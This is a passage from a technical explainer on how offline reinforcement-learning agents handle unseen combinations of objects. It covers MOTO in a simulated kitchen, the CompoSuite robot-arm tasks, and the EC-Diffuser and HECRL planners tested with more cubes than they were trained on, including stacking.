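Their method, MOTO, learns a world model from camera images. It trains an agent inside the model, with a penalty where seven predictors disagree, and then trains the agent further in the simulator. They tested the model as it was before the simulator training, using successful episodes from the fully trained agent. They gave the model the part of each episode in which the first three objects were finished, along with the remaining actions. The model correctly predicted a kitchen with all four objects finished, and its average predicted reward was 3.63, although it had never been trained on a reward above 3.

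The reward is additive, which makes it easier to predict. A state with the first three objects finished is worth 3, a state with only the light on is worth 1, and the starting state is worth 0, so an additive rule gives 3 + 1 − 0 = 4 for the missing combination. The prediction also started from a familiar combination of three finished objects, so it tested an unfamiliar result more than unfamiliar states on the way.

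The agent also solved the whole task inside the model, with an average final reward of 3.52. But Rafailov and colleagues conclude that the offline data were not enough to learn the dynamics adequately. A model may represent what the finished kitchen looks like and still mispredict whether a particular arm movement will flip the switch.

Practice in the simulator filled this gap. After 500,000 steps there, including early attempts, MOTO succeeded 90.5% of the time. DreamerV2, a similar agent without the uncertainty penalty or the imitation of recorded actions, reached 13.5%. In the "mixed" task, where the recordings include a few complete solutions, MOTO scored 100% and DreamerV2 scored 77.5%. MOTO therefore shows that a model can predict an unseen combination from offline data, but it reached 90.5% only after practice in the simulator.

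### Combinations that last a whole episode

In CompoSuite, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, the combination stays the same throughout an episode, as on the roundabout, whereas in the kitchen it changes as the robot works. Each task combines a robot, an object, an obstacle and an objective, such as pushing the object or putting it on a shelf. There are four options for each element, which gives 4⁴ = 256 tasks. An agent cannot turn one robot into another, so exploration within the training tasks would never produce a missing combination.

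Hussing, Mendez and colleagues recorded four datasets of 256 million transitions each, using agents of different skill, for *Robotic Manipulation Datasets for Offline Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Experimenters choose which tasks to train on, so they know which combinations are absent. Networks with a compositional structure did better than ordinary ones, but the methods failed to use that structure to generalise to unseen tasks. This is a more direct test than the button puzzles, and the result is less encouraging, though it does not cover the newer methods in the OGBench table.

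### Policies that treat a scene as a set of objects

Another approach is to build a policy that handles each object separately. *EC-Diffuser* (Qi, Haramati et al., 2025) applies this idea to a diffusion planner that imitates recorded behaviour. An image network first divides each camera image into "particles", each a short list of numbers for the position, size, depth, transparency and appearance of one part of the scene. The planner receives the particles from the current image and from an image of the goal. Like Duan and colleagues' planner, it generates future states (here as particles) together with actions, and replans after every action.

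The planner applies the same weights to every particle. Particles exchange information through attention, the mechanism that Duan and colleagues' planner uses to read the latent vector. Here each particle has its own query, and its output includes a weighted sum over all the particles. The order of the terms doesn't affect a sum, so swapping two particles only swaps their outputs. The slots are therefore interchangeable, so what the policy learns about a cube in one slot applies in all of them.

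Attention also works for any number of particles, but the weights shift as the number grows. Suppose the product of query and key is 2 higher for the relevant particle than for each other particle. The relevant particle gets 79% of the weight among three particles but only 60% among six. A policy may therefore respond differently when there are more objects, even though it can accept them as input.

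In a task where a robot arm pushes three cubes to their goals, EC-Diffuser succeeded 89.4% of the time. The success rate fell to 0.8% without the division into particles, and to 52.9% when the planner generated only actions, not future particles. A policy that used the same particles but predicted a single action directly succeeded 14.1% of the time. Such a policy tends to average over the six possible orders of pushing the cubes.

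Qi and colleagues also tested EC-Diffuser in the simulated kitchen, where it reached an average of 3.03 of four goals. They drew these goals from the dataset, so the score does not measure performance on unseen combinations.

### More objects than in training

To test new numbers of objects, Qi and colleagues trained EC-Diffuser on scenes with three cubes, each scene's colours drawn at random from six, and tested it with up to six cubes. *Hierarchical Entity-centric Reinforcement Learning with Factored Subgoal Diffusion* (Haramati, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test of HECRL, a successor that combines the same kind of diffusion model with a value function. The robot in this test can lift cubes as well as push them, and in the version shown here it receives the true positions instead of images.

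| Cubes | EC-Diffuser, all cubes at their goals | EC-Diffuser, share of cubes at their goals | HECRL, all cubes at their goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.3% | 99.3% | 97.0% |
| 2 | 96.8% | 98.1% | 94.0% |
| 3 (training) | 83.3% | 88.6% | 82.5% |
| 4 | 62.5% | 85.8% | 65.3% |
| 5 | 44.8% | 76.7% | 49.0% |
| 6 | 24.0% | 71.1% | 25.7% |

The policies' training data certainly contained no scenes with four or more cubes. Success should decline somewhat as cubes are added, because each one is another chance to fail. If six cubes were no harder than two separate scenes of three, EC-Diffuser would succeed 0.833² = 69% of the time. It succeeded 24% of the time, so the larger scenes caused other problems too, perhaps because the cubes had less room.

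Two details make EC-Diffuser's test easier than mixed traffic. The model's image network had already trained on pictures of six cubes, so such scenes were new only to the planner. Because the three training cubes had random colours, every pair of colours occurred together many times, so the test varies the number of objects but not which kinds occur together.

HECRL reaches distant goals through intermediate ones. Its diffusion model proposes several states that the robot might reach soon. HECRL then uses a value function to discard those that seem too far away and pick the one closest to the final goal. A second policy pursues that state for a fixed number of steps. In tasks with three cubes, the proposals changed the position of only 1.0 to 1.4 cubes on average, while a network that made a single averaged prediction moved almost all three at once. Changing one cube at a time keeps each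 intermediate goal simple, even if the final arrangement is new. However, some proposals are invalid, such as those that show the same cube both at its current position and at its goal.

The intermediate goals helped most when the robot worked from images. Success rose from 25.0% to 64.3% with three cubes and from 1.5% to 9.5% with six. Haramati and colleagues also set a stricter test than OGBench, which ends an episode as soon as the robot reaches the goal. In their test, the robot has to keep the cubes in place, so it can't succeed by passing through the goal by chance.

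### When objects affect each other

Cubes that go to separate places hardly affect one another, but cubes in a stack do. The robot has to build from the bottom up, and a careless movement can knock over what it has already built. Haramati and colleagues tested both cases, again with policies trained on three cubes:

| | EC-Diffuser | HECRL |
|---|---|---|
| Placing three cubes (training number) | 44.8% | 82.5% |
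| Placing four cubes | 42.8% | 65.3% |
| Stacking with three cubes (training number) | 43.8% | 43.5% |
| Stacking with four cubes | 1.5% | 28.8% |

EC-Diffuser did about equally well at placing and stacking three cubes. Adding a fourth cube lowered its success rate by two percentage points when placing and 42 when stacking. Its architecture was the same in both tasks, so the ability to accept another object cannot explain the difference. The policy also has to account for how the extra object affects the others, and scenes with three cubes may not contain the relations that a scene with four requires. HECRL did better with the extra cube, but its success rate still fell by a third.

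EC-Diffuser also performed poorly at turning T-shaped blocks to a required angle, a task in which small differences in contact matter. Its average error was about 47 degrees with three blocks, as in training, and about 54 degrees with four, compared with 90 degrees for a random policy. Adding a fourth block increased the error only slightly, but the error was already large with three.

A driving policy of this kind would ignore the order in which the vehicles are listed in its input, as Leurent and Mercat's network does. But it would have learned its attention weights between a surrounding car and a bicycle from training data in which the two never appeared together. A car stuck behind a bicycle is also constrained by it, which makes the car more like a cube in a stack than a cube with its own place on the table.
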